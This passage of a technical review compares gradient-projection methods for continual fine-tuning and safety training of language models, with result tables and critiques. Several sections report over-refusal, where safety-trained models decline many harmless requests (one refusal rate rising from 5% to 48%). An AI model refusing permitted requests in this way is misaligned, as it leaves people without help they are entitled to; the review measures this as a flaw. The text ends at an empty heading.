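Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Gradient Low-Rank Projection Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, object that constraining the adapters' parameters only approximates constraining the gradients. Their method, GORP, projects the gradients instead. It trains LoRA adapters in some layers and full weight matrices in others, and compresses the gradients of the full matrices to save memory. After each task, GORP extends a protected subspace for each layer, much as Gradient Projection Memory does, and during later tasks it projects each gradient away from this subspace. It builds the subspace from Adam's running average of recent gradients rather than from a sample of layer inputs. The researchers argue that a small sample of inputs may represent a large model's data poorly. GORP limits the subspace's size by dropping the directions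 with the smallest singular values, so some protection is lost as tasks accumulate.

The table gives the average accuracies that Wang, Lyu and colleagues report for T5-Large (770 million parameters) after it learned a sequence of text-classification and question-answering tasks. Each figure is an average over three task orders.

| Method | 4 tasks | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One LoRA adapter for all tasks | 43.7% | 1.8% |
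| A new adapter for each task, no penalty | 66.4% | 56.7% |
| Replay | 57.8% | 45.4% |
| O-LoRA | 75.8% | 69.6% |
| GORP | 79.8% | 76.0% |
| Joint training on all tasks | 80.0% | 76.5% |

Most of O-LoRA's advantage over a single adapter came from giving each task its own adapter. The orthogonality penalty added another 9 points on the short sequence and 13 on the long one. GORP almost matched joint training. On four tasks, it lost an average of 0.8 points on earlier tasks, against 7.8 for O-LoRA, and on fifteen tasks it lost 4.3 against 16.4. But when GORP projected only the adapters' gradients and left out the full matrices, it beat O-LoRA by just 0.7 points, so its lead depends heavily on the extra trainable parameters.

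Neither O-LoRA nor GORP protects the original model. On the first task, O-LoRA's penalty has no terms and GORP's subspace is empty, so fine-tuning is unconstrained. Fine-tuning on later tasks avoids the directions used for the first task, but these may not be the ones that matter for the abilities learned in pre-training.

Wang, Chen and colleagues ran a small test of general knowledge. A version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions initially scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing gives 25%. After training on a sequence of classification tasks, the model scored 23.3% with a single adapter, 28.6% with separate adapters and 33.6% with O-LoRA. This is encouraging, but it comes from one model and one task order, and even the initial score was only 12.5 points above chance. Wang, Lyu and colleagues tested GORP on fine-tuning tasks and on transfer to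 a task the model had not been trained on, but not on a benchmark of general abilities.

### Earlier tasks kept, general abilities lost

*Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of forgetting in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model learned eight tasks in sequence, including science questions, meeting summaries, code completion and arithmetic. Each was then tested for general abilities on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming exercises). The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over three task orders.

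| Method | Average score on the eight tasks | Change on earlier tasks | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training of all weights | 29.7 | −16.6 | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| GEM | 36.8 | −9.9 | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Replay throughout training | 42.6 | −1.7 | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| One LoRA adapter | 40.8 | −4.9 | 34.1% | 28.7% |
| O-LoRA | 41.5 | −4.6 | 40.2% | 27.4% |

Replay shows the difference between the two kinds of forgetting most clearly. Rehearsing the earlier fine-tuning tasks almost eliminated forgetting of them, but the model could barely solve a mathematics problem or write a working program. GEM, which also protects only the earlier tasks, did no better on general abilities. The experiment did not test replaying general text, so these results don't show whether that would help.

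The LoRA methods kept far more general ability than the first three methods, but they trained far fewer parameters and used a learning rate ten times as high. Comparing O-LoRA with a single adapter is fairer, and those results vary by model. On GSM8K, O-LoRA was ahead on Llama 3 and Gemma 2 (55.5% against 44.6% on Gemma 2), about level on Mistral (20.2% against 21.0%) and far behind on Qwen3.5 (36.6% against 70.9%). On HumanEval, O-LoRA's average was lower than the single adapter's on all four models. Keeping successive tasks apart is therefore not a reliable way to preserve what the model knew before them. O-LoRA has also failed to preserve safe behaviour in other tests.

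### Protecting the largest directions in the weights

The fine-tuner does have the original weights, and these need no data to analyse. Singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W₀ = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Each piece multiplies the input's component along vᵢ by the singular value σᵢ and outputs the result along uᵢ. The vectors vᵢ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the vectors uᵢ. For inputs of a given length, the pieces with the largest singular values can produce the largest outputs.

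Xiong and Xie (2026), in *OPLoRA*, keep a LoRA update away from the k largest pieces. Let the columns of U_k and V_k be the k leading output and input directions. OPLoRA replaces the usual update BA with

ΔW = (I − U_kU_kᵀ) BA (I − V_kV_kᵀ)

The right-hand projection makes the update ignore any part of the input that lies along a leading input direction. The left-hand one stops it from writing to a leading output direction. For every protected piece, ΔWvᵢ = 0, so the new matrix W′ = W₀ + ΔW satisfies

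W′vᵢ = W₀vᵢ = σᵢuᵢ

By the same argument on the other side, uᵢᵀΔW = 0. All k pieces survive exactly, whatever values training gives to A and B.

Both projections are necessary. For example, if a layer's weight matrix has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), its largest piece maps (1, 0) to (3, 0). Protecting that piece with both projections lets training change only the bottom-right entry. With only the left projection, training could also change the bottom-left entry from 0 to 1, and the layer would then map (1, 0) to (3, 1).

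OPLoRA also avoids a problem that Adam causes for other projection methods. Adam adjusts A and B, and OPLoRA applies its projections afterwards, so Adam's rescaling cannot push the update back into a protected direction. In practice, a tiny part of the update still lies in the protected directions, because Xiong and Xie compute the leading directions approximately. In the matrix they examined, with k = 128, about 0.3% of the update's squared length lay in the protected output directions.

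This guarantee is exact for the pieces of the matrix, but the model's behaviour can still change because real inputs mix many directions. If training raises the bottom-right entry in the example from 1 to 2, the output for (1, 0) stays the same, but the output for (1, 1) changes from (3, 1) to (3, 2). Gradient Projection Memory instead protects a layer's response to the old inputs, which requires access to those inputs.

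### Do large singular values carry the important knowledge?

OPLoRA assumes that the essential knowledge is in the components of a weight matrix with the largest singular values. Xiong and Xie argue that these values fall off quickly, so a few directions hold most of a layer's content. But a large singular value shows that the layer amplifies a direction strongly, which doesn't establish how much the model's abilities depend on it.

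*Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) tested this by deleting groups of singular values and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. Deleting the largest did the most damage in every type of matrix, which supports the assumption. But in some matrices, including two in the feed-forward layers, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting a tenth from the middle. Many studies place factual knowledge in the feed-forward layers, but they do not establish which singular values store it, as *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance* (2026) notes.

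Two other LoRA variants, PiSSA and MiLoRA, offer a rough comparison. PiSSA starts training from a matrix's largest pieces and MiLoRA from its smallest, so on this assumption MiLoRA should forget less. In experiments by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, MiLoRA kept more mathematical ability than PiSSA on Llama 3 (44.3% against 25.7% on GSM8K) and Mistral (28.5% against 11.9%). The two were level on Qwen3.5, and PiSSA did better on Gemma 2, where MiLoRA's score collapsed in one of the three task orders.

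Wang, Zhang and colleagues also propose finding the important directions more directly, by running public text through the model. Their method, SVC, estimates how much changing each piece's directions would alter a layer's output on 30,000 unlabelled samples, two-thirds of them web text and one-third Python code. It trains all the singular values, but changes the directions only in pieces where the estimated damage is low and the benefit to the new task is high enough to justify the change. SVC selects what to train and does not project gradients during training, but its measure of damage comes from Gradient Projection Memory, with public text in place of the missing data.

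They tested the measure on Llama 3 8B by training the same number of pieces from different parts of the ranking. After the eight tasks, the model scored 2.7% on GSM8K when they trained the pieces with the highest estimated harm, 44.1% with pieces from the middle, and 51.4% with the lowest. Changing some pieces is therefore much more damaging than changing others. The estimated harm rises with the singular value, but it also depends on the text and the new task's gradient, so this result does not show that the singular value alone is a good guide.

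With its full selection procedure, SVC averaged 50.0% on GSM8K over the three task orders, compared with 34.1% for a single LoRA adapter, and it also did better on the eight tasks. Its advantage on HumanEval was smaller, 30.5% compared with 28.7%, even though the reference text included a good deal of Python.

### How much does OPLoRA preserve?

Xiong and Xie fine-tuned two models on commonsense questions, mathematics or code, starting from the original model each time. They then tested each fine-tuned model on three benchmarks outside the area it was trained on. The table shows the average of the three scores.

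| Fine-tuned on | Model | Plain LoRA | OPLoRA, k = 16 | OPLoRA, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | LLaMA-2 7B | 30.8% | 30.8% | 31.3% |
| Commonsense | Qwen2.5 7B | 49.5% | 50.3% | 49.9% |
| Mathematics | LLaMA-2 7B | 49.6% | 51.2% | 51.7% |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B | 61.0% | 61.3% | 61.8% |
| Code | LLaMA-2 7B | 56.1% | 56.3% | 56.5% |
| Code | Qwen2.5 7B | 60.3% | 60.5% | 60.7% |

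With k = 128, OPLoRA did better than plain LoRA in all six cases, but by less than a point in five of them. In the sixth, LLaMA-2 trained on mathematics, most of the two-point gain came from a single benchmark of easy science questions. In the first row, the three scores averaged for k = 16 are identical to plain LoRA's, which may be a copying error. The paper gives no margins of error.

The paper also gives no scores for the original models, so readers can't tell how much plain LoRA forgot. If it forgot little, a small gain could be most of the possible improvement. The restriction did not seem to impair learning. After training on mathematics, LLaMA-2 scored 49.4% on GSM8K with k = 128, against 44.9% with plain LoRA.

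OPLoRA has the opposite weakness to O-LoRA, since it can leave earlier fine-tuning unprotected. If a developer merges one task's update into the weights and then fine-tunes the result on a second task, the second round of training can overwrite the first update. This is because the first update lies outside the leading directions that OPLoRA protects, unless it has grown large enough to join them. Xiong and Xie ran only single fine-tunings, so they did not measure this.

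*Sculpting Subspaces* (2025) applies a similar idea to sequences of tasks and to all of a model's weights. It uses singular value decomposition to identify critical directions and keeps new updates orthogonal to them. The paper reports that general abilities, instruction-following and safety survived. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran this method on Llama 3 8B, it averaged only 2.5% on GSM8K and lost 10.9 points on earlier tasks. They used one learning rate for all the methods that train every weight, and five passes over each task's data, so poorly suited settings might explain part of the failure. Even so, the method evidently does not protect existing abilities in every training set-up.

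### Generating the text a model is about to forget

A developer who knows which ability to protect can compute a reference gradient on a small curated dataset. Wang, Li and colleagues address the case where nobody has chosen an ability to protect. Their method, EOUPCT, gets text from the original model. They reason that a model trained to imitate its data can produce similar text. The method then searches for the text on which training for the new task would harm the model's performance most.

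The search adjusts a soft prompt, a short list of vectors that takes the place of word vectors at the start of the model's input. Unlike words, these vectors can change by small amounts, so gradient-based training can improve them. The frozen original model then generates a continuation of the prompt, typically 16 or 32 tokens long.

Ordinary generation would break this search, because picking one token from the vocabulary is an all-or-nothing choice with no useful derivative. EOUPCT therefore uses the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation. It adds random noise εᵢ to each token's score zᵢ and turns the results into weights:

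πᵢ = exp((zᵢ + εᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((zⱼ + εⱼ)/τ)

The next item in the text is the weighted average of the token vectors, using these weights. For example, if two tokens have vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and weights 0.8 and 0.2, the model receives (0.8, 0.2), which corresponds to no real word. As the temperature τ approaches zero, one weight approaches 1 and the result approaches an ordinary token's vector. At any temperature above zero, a small change in the prompt produces a small change in the text. To save memory, EOUPCT averages only the 50 highest-scoring tokens at each position.

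EOUPCT then measures how far the model has drifted on this text. Its loss, L_pre, is the mean squared difference between the internal representations of the original model and those of the model being trained. Wang, Li and colleagues call the gradient of this loss, g_pre, an estimate of the pre-training gradient, but it is more precisely the gradient of a penalty on drift. While the two models are identical, L_pre and its gradient are zero on any text.

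This is where the virtual step comes in. EOUPCT computes the new task's gradient g_new and imagines taking a step of size α:

θ_virt = θ − αg_new

It adjusts the prompt to make L_pre as large as possible at θ_virt, while the real parameters stay where they are. To first order,

L_pre(θ_virt) ≈ L_pre(θ) − α⟨g_new, g_pre⟩

so the search favours text whose gradient conflicts with the new task's. Maximising the conflict directly would require second derivatives, which are very expensive in a large model. The paper calls the two searches equivalent, but the first term on the right also depends on the prompt, so the search favours text on which the model has already drifted as well.

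Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, with an original value of 0. The drift loss is θ² on one text and 4θ² on another, and the new task's gradient is −1. At θ = 0, both drift losses and their gradients are zero, so they don't distinguish the two texts. A virtual step to θ = 0.1 gives losses of 0.01 and 0.04, and the search picks the second text. But that text's drift gradient is still zero at the real parameter value, so there is nothing to project. After a real step to 0.1, the gradient is 0.8, which conflicts with −1. EOUPCT can therefore begin to project only after the model has started to drift.

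### The Pareto optimizer

EOUPCT's update, which Wang, Li and colleagues call a Pareto optimizer, has four steps.

1. Adjust the soft prompt as above, with a penalty if its gradient resembles those from earlier prompts, so that different prompts cover different knowledge. Then compute g_pre at the real parameters.
2. Project both g_new and g_pre away from the stored gradients of earlier fine-tuning tasks, one for each task.
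3. If the two results conflict, project the new task's gradient away from g_pre.
4. Step against the sum of the two.

The third step is a one-sided version of PCGrad. The fourth goes further than projection, because adding g_pre to the update trains the model to match the original on the generated text. In the running example, with g_new = (4, −3), g_pre = (0, 1) and no stored gradients, projection gives (4, 0) and the final update is (4, 1). This is equivalent to one step of training on L_new + 4L_pre. It lowers the drift loss by η, while projection alone would leave that loss unchanged.

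Wang, Li and colleagues also offer a proof that forgetting over the whole pre-training distribution stays below ε + δ. ε is an upper limit on the drift loss for the worst text that any soft prompt can produce, and δ is the error in approximating real pre-training text with generated text. The proof assumes that the search finds that worst text, that the update keeps its loss below ε, and that a short prompt can produce a close match for anything in the pre-training data. The last assumption is doubtful when the prompt is only a few dozen tokens long. Wang, Li and colleagues reply that the generated text only has to cover what the model might forget while learning the current task, but they do not measure how well it does so.

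### What EOUPCT preserved

The experiments used 15 tasks from SuperNI, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. The tasks included summarising, dialogue, sentiment analysis, information extraction and question answering. Six models learned them in three orders, using LoRA adapters of rank 4. Nine of MMLU's 57 subjects served as the test of general knowledge, in three groups: science and mathematics, humanities, and other.

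The table shows how many points each model lost, so lower is better. The SuperNI figures are losses on earlier fine-tuning tasks, averaged over the three orders. The MMLU figures are the final model's losses relative to the original model, with the three subject groups weighted equally.

| Model | SuperNI: LoRA | SuperNI: O-LoRA | SuperNI: EOUPCT | MMLU: LoRA | MMLU: O-LoRA | MMLU: EOUPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
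| Qwen3-8B | 8.7 | 7.9 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.2 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 20.8 | 12.6 | 7.2 | 9.1 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Llama3-3B | 14.3 | 17.3 | 9.3 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Gemma2-9B | 17.9 | 13.4 | 4.9 | 12.7 | 10.9 | 3.0 |
| Gemma2-2B | 22.8 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 11.3 | 8.0 | 2.4 |

EOUPCT caused the least forgetting of both kinds on every model. Compared with plain sequential LoRA, it reduced the drop in MMLU score by 2.1 points on Llama3-3B to 9.7 points on Gemma2-9B. It also scored higher than plain LoRA on the fine-tuning tasks, so it did not preserve knowledge simply by learning less. Some forgetting remained, especially in the humanities, where Qwen3-4B lost 5.2 points.

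The experiments include no replay baseline, so they do not show whether EOUPCT works better than rehearsing examples from the earlier tasks. For general knowledge, a more informative comparison would be to have the original model generate ordinary text and train the new model to match the original on that text, without search or projection. If this did as well as EOUPCT, most of the method's complexity would be unnecessary.

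Wang, Li and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. On Qwen3-4B, the full method lost 0.7 points in the science and mathematics subjects, against 4.5 for plain LoRA. It lost 2.0 points without the search for vulnerable text and 3.0 without the projection away from g_pre. Removing the projection away from earlier fine-tuning tasks did the most harm, with a loss of 4.1 points, and it also did the most harm on the two other models they tested this way. This is surprising because that projection does not refer to pre-training. It may help by limiting how far the model moves over the whole sequence of tasks.

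None of these tests kept the projections while leaving g_pre, the generated text's gradient, out of the final sum. The results therefore support the full method, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from the projections and how much comes from training on the generated text.

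## Does projection keep general abilities while a model is trained to be safe?

Models keep more of their general abilities when safety training uses projection, but it is less clear that projection is the reason. In the main study, projection cut the average loss of general ability by nearly two-thirds on one model and more than three-quarters on another, while average safety scores stayed about the same. But the study mentions no repeated runs. An outside test of a related method found that reinforcement learning without projection kept general abilities equally well. The related method and another from November 2026 also left models refusing many more harmless requests.

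### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the drop in general abilities that safety training can cause. Sun and colleagues define it as

Δ_tax = Φ(θ_before) − Φ(θ_after)

where Φ is the model's score on a set of general tests. *EOPSA* (2026) gives a recent example. Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, initially averaged 62.8% on four tests of mathematics, science and programming. After safety training with five different methods, it averaged between 57.3% and 60.5%. The tax can also fall unevenly. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) found that safety training by reinforcement learning cut a model's score on visual mathematics problems by 17.5%, while simple questions about images were largely unaffected.

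A model can score lower after safety training without having lost an ability. The training can cause over-refusal, where the model declines harmless requests and so loses marks on questions it could still answer.

Sun and colleagues treat the tax as a kind of catastrophic forgetting, in which safety updates interfere with directions that support older abilities. They say the choice of data and the model's readiness to refuse also contribute. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) points to another cause that projection would not address directly, which is fine-tuning on answers prepared in advance instead of correcting the text the model produces during training.

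### How OGPSA works

The method of Sun and colleagues, Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), protects two abilities using 200 examples of each. The helpfulness examples come from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers to general requests, and the truthfulness examples from HaluEval, which pairs correct answers with made-up ones. Training then repeats these steps:

1. At regular intervals, compute a reference gradient for each ability on a small batch of its examples.
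2. Make the reference gradients perpendicular with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, dropping any that is almost a combination of the others.
3. At every step, compute the safety gradient and subtract its components along the stored vectors.
4. Step against what is left.

The protected subspace therefore has at most two dimensions, in a parameter space with more than seven billion.

Sun and colleagues prove that this is the steepest permitted descent. Let g be the safety gradient, and split it into a part g∥ inside the protected subspace and a part g⊥ perpendicular to it. A permitted direction v has length 1 and is perpendicular to every reference gradient, so ⟨g∥, v⟩ = 0. The rate at which the safety loss changes along v is then

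⟨g, v⟩ = ⟨g⊥, v⟩ ≥ −‖g⊥‖

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and its two sides are equal only when v points exactly opposite to g⊥, which is the direction OGPSA takes.

For example, suppose the safety gradient is (3, 4, 2) and the only reference gradient is (0, 0, 1). OGPSA steps against (3, 4, 0), which lowers the safety loss at a rate of 5 per unit of distance. Another permitted direction, (−1, 0, 0), lowers it at a rate of 3. OGPSA's direction lowers the safety loss fastest only among directions that leave the reference losses unchanged. Like OGD, the method projects even when the gradients agree, as they do here, so it removes any improvement the safety step would have made to the protected abilities.

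### Results after both stages of training

Sun and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 10,000 safety examples, using supervised fine-tuning alone, DPO alone, or supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. In every example, the model was trained to imitate or prefer a refusal written by GPT-4o-mini. They compared OGPSA with plain safety training and three common remedies: averaging the weights of the original and safety-trained models, training only LoRA adapters, and mixing in 10,000 general examples from UltraFeedback.

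The table shows average scores on the study's four safety tests and six general tests after fine-tuning and DPO in sequence. Higher is better for both.

| Method | Qwen: safety | Qwen: general | Llama: safety | Llama: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.8 | 56.9 | 62.7 | 49.3 |
| Plain safety training | 88.4 | 51.8 | 79.7 | 43.1 |
| Weight averaging | 77.6 | 54.5 | 72.7 | 48.2 |
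| LoRA | 89.2 | 42.9 | 80.1 | 32.8 |
| Mixed-in general data | 73.7 | 54.1 | 69.2 | 48.0 |
| OGPSA | 87.8 | 55.0 | 80.0 | 47.9 |

OGPSA reduced the tax from 5.1 points to 1.9 on Qwen and from 6.3 to 1.4 on Llama. Weight averaging and mixed-in data kept about as much general ability, but their safety scores were 7 to 14 points lower than OGPSA's. The paper reports only one setting for each, and a smaller share of general data might have balanced safety and general ability better. LoRA did far worse on general tests here than in the experiments on sequences of tasks described earlier, perhaps partly because its learning rate here was 100 times that of the other methods.

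The individual tests show losses as well as gains.

| Test | Qwen: original | Qwen: plain | Qwen: OGPSA | Llama: original | Llama: plain | Llama: OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (disguised harmful requests) | 44.83 | 95.53 | 97.14 | 56.59 | 99.87 | 94.48 |
| WildChat (toxic requests from real chats) | 16.00 | 65.80 | 63.60 | 15.80 | 59.40 | 45.80 |
| XSTest (harmful prompts only) | 65.50 | 92.50 | 90.50 | 88.50 | 87.00 | 91.50 |
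| Stereotype (requests involving prejudice) | 96.74 | 99.62 | 100.00 | 89.85 | 72.61 | 88.12 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.33 | 0.53 | 3.03 | 1.90 | 0.28 | 3.28 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.18 | 30.98 | 31.31 | 22.90 | 26.94 | 27.95 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 73.50 | 72.14 | 70.64 | 71.07 | 69.00 | 70.00 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 64.33 | 51.94 | 63.96 | 67.28 | 43.25 | 57.67 |
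| HHH (choosing helpful, honest answers) | 88.77 | 88.36 | 88.98 | 86.61 | 84.53 | 84.98 |
| AdvGLUE (deliberately altered text) | 77.55 | 66.92 | 72.35 | 46.30 | 34.51 | 43.73 |

OGPSA's largest improvement over plain training on the general tests was in following instructions, by 12 points on Qwen and 14 on Llama. On Qwen, the MMLU score fell further with OGPSA than with plain training. On Llama, OGPSA was less safe than plain training on two of the four safety tests, by 5 points on StrongReject and 14 on WildChat. Its average safety score held up mainly because plain training made Llama worse on the stereotype test and OGPSA did not.

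Sun and colleagues summarise these results with an "average gain", which rises from 33.98% with plain training to 42.74% with OGPSA on Qwen, and from 19.74% to 32.98% on Llama. This is the mean of the ten percentage changes from the original model's scores, so it gives most weight to tests with low starting scores. On Qwen, SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 of OGPSA's 8.8-point lead, although the share of correct answers on that test rose only from 0.53% to 3.03%. On Llama, OGPSA would trail plain training without SimpleQA. The simple averages in the first table are a better guide, and they also favour OGPSA.

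The SimpleQA scores are also hard to interpret. Every safety example teaches a refusal, so plain training may have taught the models to decline factual questions rather than making them forget the answers. The study used only the harmful half of XSTest and had no test of over-refusal, so we can't tell which happened.

With DPO alone, the results depended on the model. Plain DPO barely reduced Qwen's IFEval score, so OGPSA had little to recover, but it raised StrongReject from 63.60 to 72.64. On Llama, OGPSA raised IFEval from 41.22 to 63.77 but lowered StrongReject from 97.66 to 85.89. To first order, removing part of a gradient cannot make the safety loss fall faster, so the safety gain on Qwen must have another explanation, such as better generalisation or chance. OGPSA also lowered the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack on Qwen, from 54% to 24% after DPO and from 32% to 26%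 after fine-tuning.

The revised version of the paper adds a comparison with Gradient Projection Memory, which protects each layer's response to old inputs. On Qwen after fine-tuning, Gradient Projection Memory scored close to OGPSA on IFEval (61.92 against 63.03) and StrongReject (86.66 against 87.37). The clear difference was again on SimpleQA, where it scored 1.06 and OGPSA scored 3.61.

### How much can a few points show?

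Sun and colleagues report no error bars, but their test of sample size gives a rough idea of the noise. With 50, 100, 150 and 200 examples per ability, Qwen's IFEval scores after DPO were 61.18, 64.33, 61.92 and 63.40. There is no trend, so a difference of about three points on this test could easily be chance. For the same reason, we can't tell from this experiment which sample size is best, though even 50 examples were enough to restore the SimpleQA score.

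The same caution applies to the 1.5-point loss on MMLU and the 2-point loss on XSTest. The gains of 12 and 14 points on IFEval are too large to dismiss in this way. The SimpleQA gain is small but appears in all ten comparisons, across four model sizes and the different kinds of training. StrongReject scores on Llama are also consistently lower, whether after fine-tuning, after DPO or after both.

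One row of the main results, for Qwen after fine-tuning, also appears to combine two runs. Its HHH score of 89.97 matches the run with 150 examples per ability, but its SimpleQA score matches the run with 200. The 200-example run scored 87.07 on HHH, below the 88.34 from plain fine-tuning.

### Which abilities does a reference set protect?

Sun and colleagues varied the reference data to see whether each set protects its own ability. These are the results for Qwen after fine-tuning.

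| Reference data | StrongReject | SimpleQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain fine-tuning) | 90.48 | 0.79 | 57.30 |
| Helpfulness only | 91.60 | 1.16 | 58.04 |
| Truthfulness only | 86.09 | 3.70 | 62.85 |
| Both, averaged into one gradient | 88.60 | 3.49 | 63.40 |
| Both, as two separate gradients | 87.43 | 3.61 | 63.03 |
| 200 school mathematics problems | 91.23 | 3.44 | 60.63 |

The table only weakly supports Sun and colleagues' conclusions that developers should choose reference data to match the abilities they want to keep, and that two separate directions work better than one. The truthfulness set helped instruction following more than the helpfulness set did, and a single averaged gradient worked as well as two. Using mathematics problems as reference data restored factual recall almost completely. It also raised the score on a hard mathematics competition from 8.82 to 10.98,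 but without repeated runs this could be noise.

Projection might work mainly by weakening a general tendency to refuse, since the reference examples all reward answering a question while the safety examples reward refusing. But this doesn't explain why the helpfulness examples, which also contain answers, helped so little on SimpleQA.

### Null-space projection in reinforcement learning

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies projection to reinforcement learning. Its method, NSPO, modifies GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt, scores them, and makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. GRPO normally includes a KL penalty, a loss term that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from the original model's. NSPO replaces this penalty with a projection.

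NSPO protects input directions in each layer, as Gradient Projection Memory does. Before training, it runs 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code through the original model and collects each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix K. It then finds the input directions that these examples hardly use, which are the eigenvectors of KKᵀ with eigenvalues below 0.0005. NSPO makes these eigenvectors the columns of a matrix Û and replaces the layer's gradient D with DÛÛᵀ. The resulting update Δ satisfies ΔK ≈ 0, so the layer responds to the general examples almost as before. The method is named after the null space of K, which consists of the directions that K does not use at all.

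On Llama 3 8B, NSPO reduced the success rate of harmful requests in HarmBench from 7.5% to 0.2%. Scores stayed about the same on MMLU (63.8% before, 63.6% after) and GSM8K (75.4% and 76.4%), but the model's win rate on an instruction-following test fell from 96.2% to 93.2%. DPO on safety labels reduced the GSM8K score to 62.6%. BFPO, which trains on helpfulness and safety together, avoided this loss without projection. It scored 78.3% on GSM8K and did better than NSPO on the instruction-following test, though it was less safe on most of the safety tests.

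Niu and colleagues report standard deviations over three runs, about 1.2 points for GSM8K. The original model has a standard deviation of the same size even though they did not train it, so these figures seem to reflect noise in testing more than differences between training runs.

They also compared NSPO with GRPO. Without the KL penalty, GRPO made the models safe but significantly reduced their general abilities. With the penalty, the models kept their abilities but lost much of the safety gain. NSPO did well on both safety and general abilities. This is good evidence that projection can beat a KL penalty, but only at the one penalty strength they tested. The paper gives that strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another.

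With NSPO, increasing the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000 preserved more general ability but made the model less safe. Niu and colleagues attribute this to the smaller null space, which leaves fewer directions for safety training.

### An outside test of NSPO

*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses NSPO as a baseline for its own method, which involves no projection. The method trains a model on its own answers to match a copy of itself that can see a written safety policy. The table gives average accuracy on three tests of knowledge, science and mathematics, and the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model fully answered.

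| Model | Measure | Original | Fine-tuning | GRPO | NSPO | PolicyAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | General tests | 24.7% | 21.3% | 24.8% | 24.3% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Harmless prompts answered | 92.0% | 73.2% | 79.4% | 83.6% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | General tests | 43.8% | 38.0% | 43.6% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Harmless prompts answered | 94.4% | 81.6% | 82.0% | 84.8% | 88.8% |
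| Qwen2.5 14B | General tests | 51.8% | 46.7% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Harmless prompts answered | 96.4% | 80.0% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 90.4% |

NSPO again preserved general abilities, losing less than a point on every model. But GRPO without projection preserved them just as well, and the models trained with it were slightly safer on average. Niu and colleagues, by contrast, found large losses for GRPO without a KL penalty. The two experiments used different rewards and training data, so their GRPO results are not directly comparable.

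NSPO answered slightly more harmless prompts than GRPO, but its answer rate was still 8 to 10 percentage points below that of the original models. PolicyAlign did better than NSPO on both measures for all three models, which supports the view that training on prepared answers causes part of the tax. Wu and colleagues had an interest in that result, and may have tuned PolicyAlign, their own method, more carefully than the baselines.

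### Projecting only when safety and reasoning conflict

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines projection with replay. It trains a reasoning model on safety prompts alongside mathematics, code and other reasoning problems. If the safety gradient conflicts with the reasoning gradient g_r, the method projects the safety gradient away from g_r, then adds a multiple of g_r to the update so that the model continues to practise reasoning. When the gradients agree, it leaves them unchanged, which avoids the waste in OGPSA's rule.

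To keep more of the safety gradient, SAVeR² selects the reasoning examples that conflict with it least. But this leaves out the examples that the safety update would harm most, so the reference gradient may not represent the reasoning most at risk.

Removing the projection from the 7-billion-parameter version lowered its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 93.1% to 90.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the score fell from 33.7% to 32.5%. All the scores on that test are consistent with 166 problems, in which case the difference would be two problems. Even with projection, the model scored below the original model's 39.8% on LiveCodeBench, although the paper describes the method as effectively eliminating the safety tax. Average general ability fell only slightly, from 65.5% to 64.8%, and it rose slightly in the versions with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters.

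Safety training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate across three sets of harmless prompts from 5% to 48%. The safety-trained model's safety scores match those in the main results, so the figures for preserved reasoning apparently come from the same model. Mathematics and coding problems rarely resemble harmful requests, so a reference gradient computed from them gives little protection against this kind of refusal. Sun, Liu and colleagues reduced the rate to 22% by training on harmless prompts that look suspicious, but results on the safety tests worsened by about three points.

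## Does projection keep safe behaviour while a model is fine-tuned for something else?

Projection reduces the damage that later fine-tuning does to a model's safe behaviour, but it usually works better combined with continued training on safety examples. The extra training matters most when the new data contains harmful answers. Projection alone did best in one small experiment where the data contained no harmful answers, but the measurements were noisy.

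Safe behaviour is now the old ability and the new task is whatever a customer wants the model to do, which reverses the roles in OGPSA. Usually, the customer uploads data, and the provider fine-tunes the model and hosts the result. The provider has its own safety examples, so it can compute a reference gradient for safe behaviour. But it doesn't control the customer's data, which may pair harmful requests with answers that comply.

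### SafeGrad

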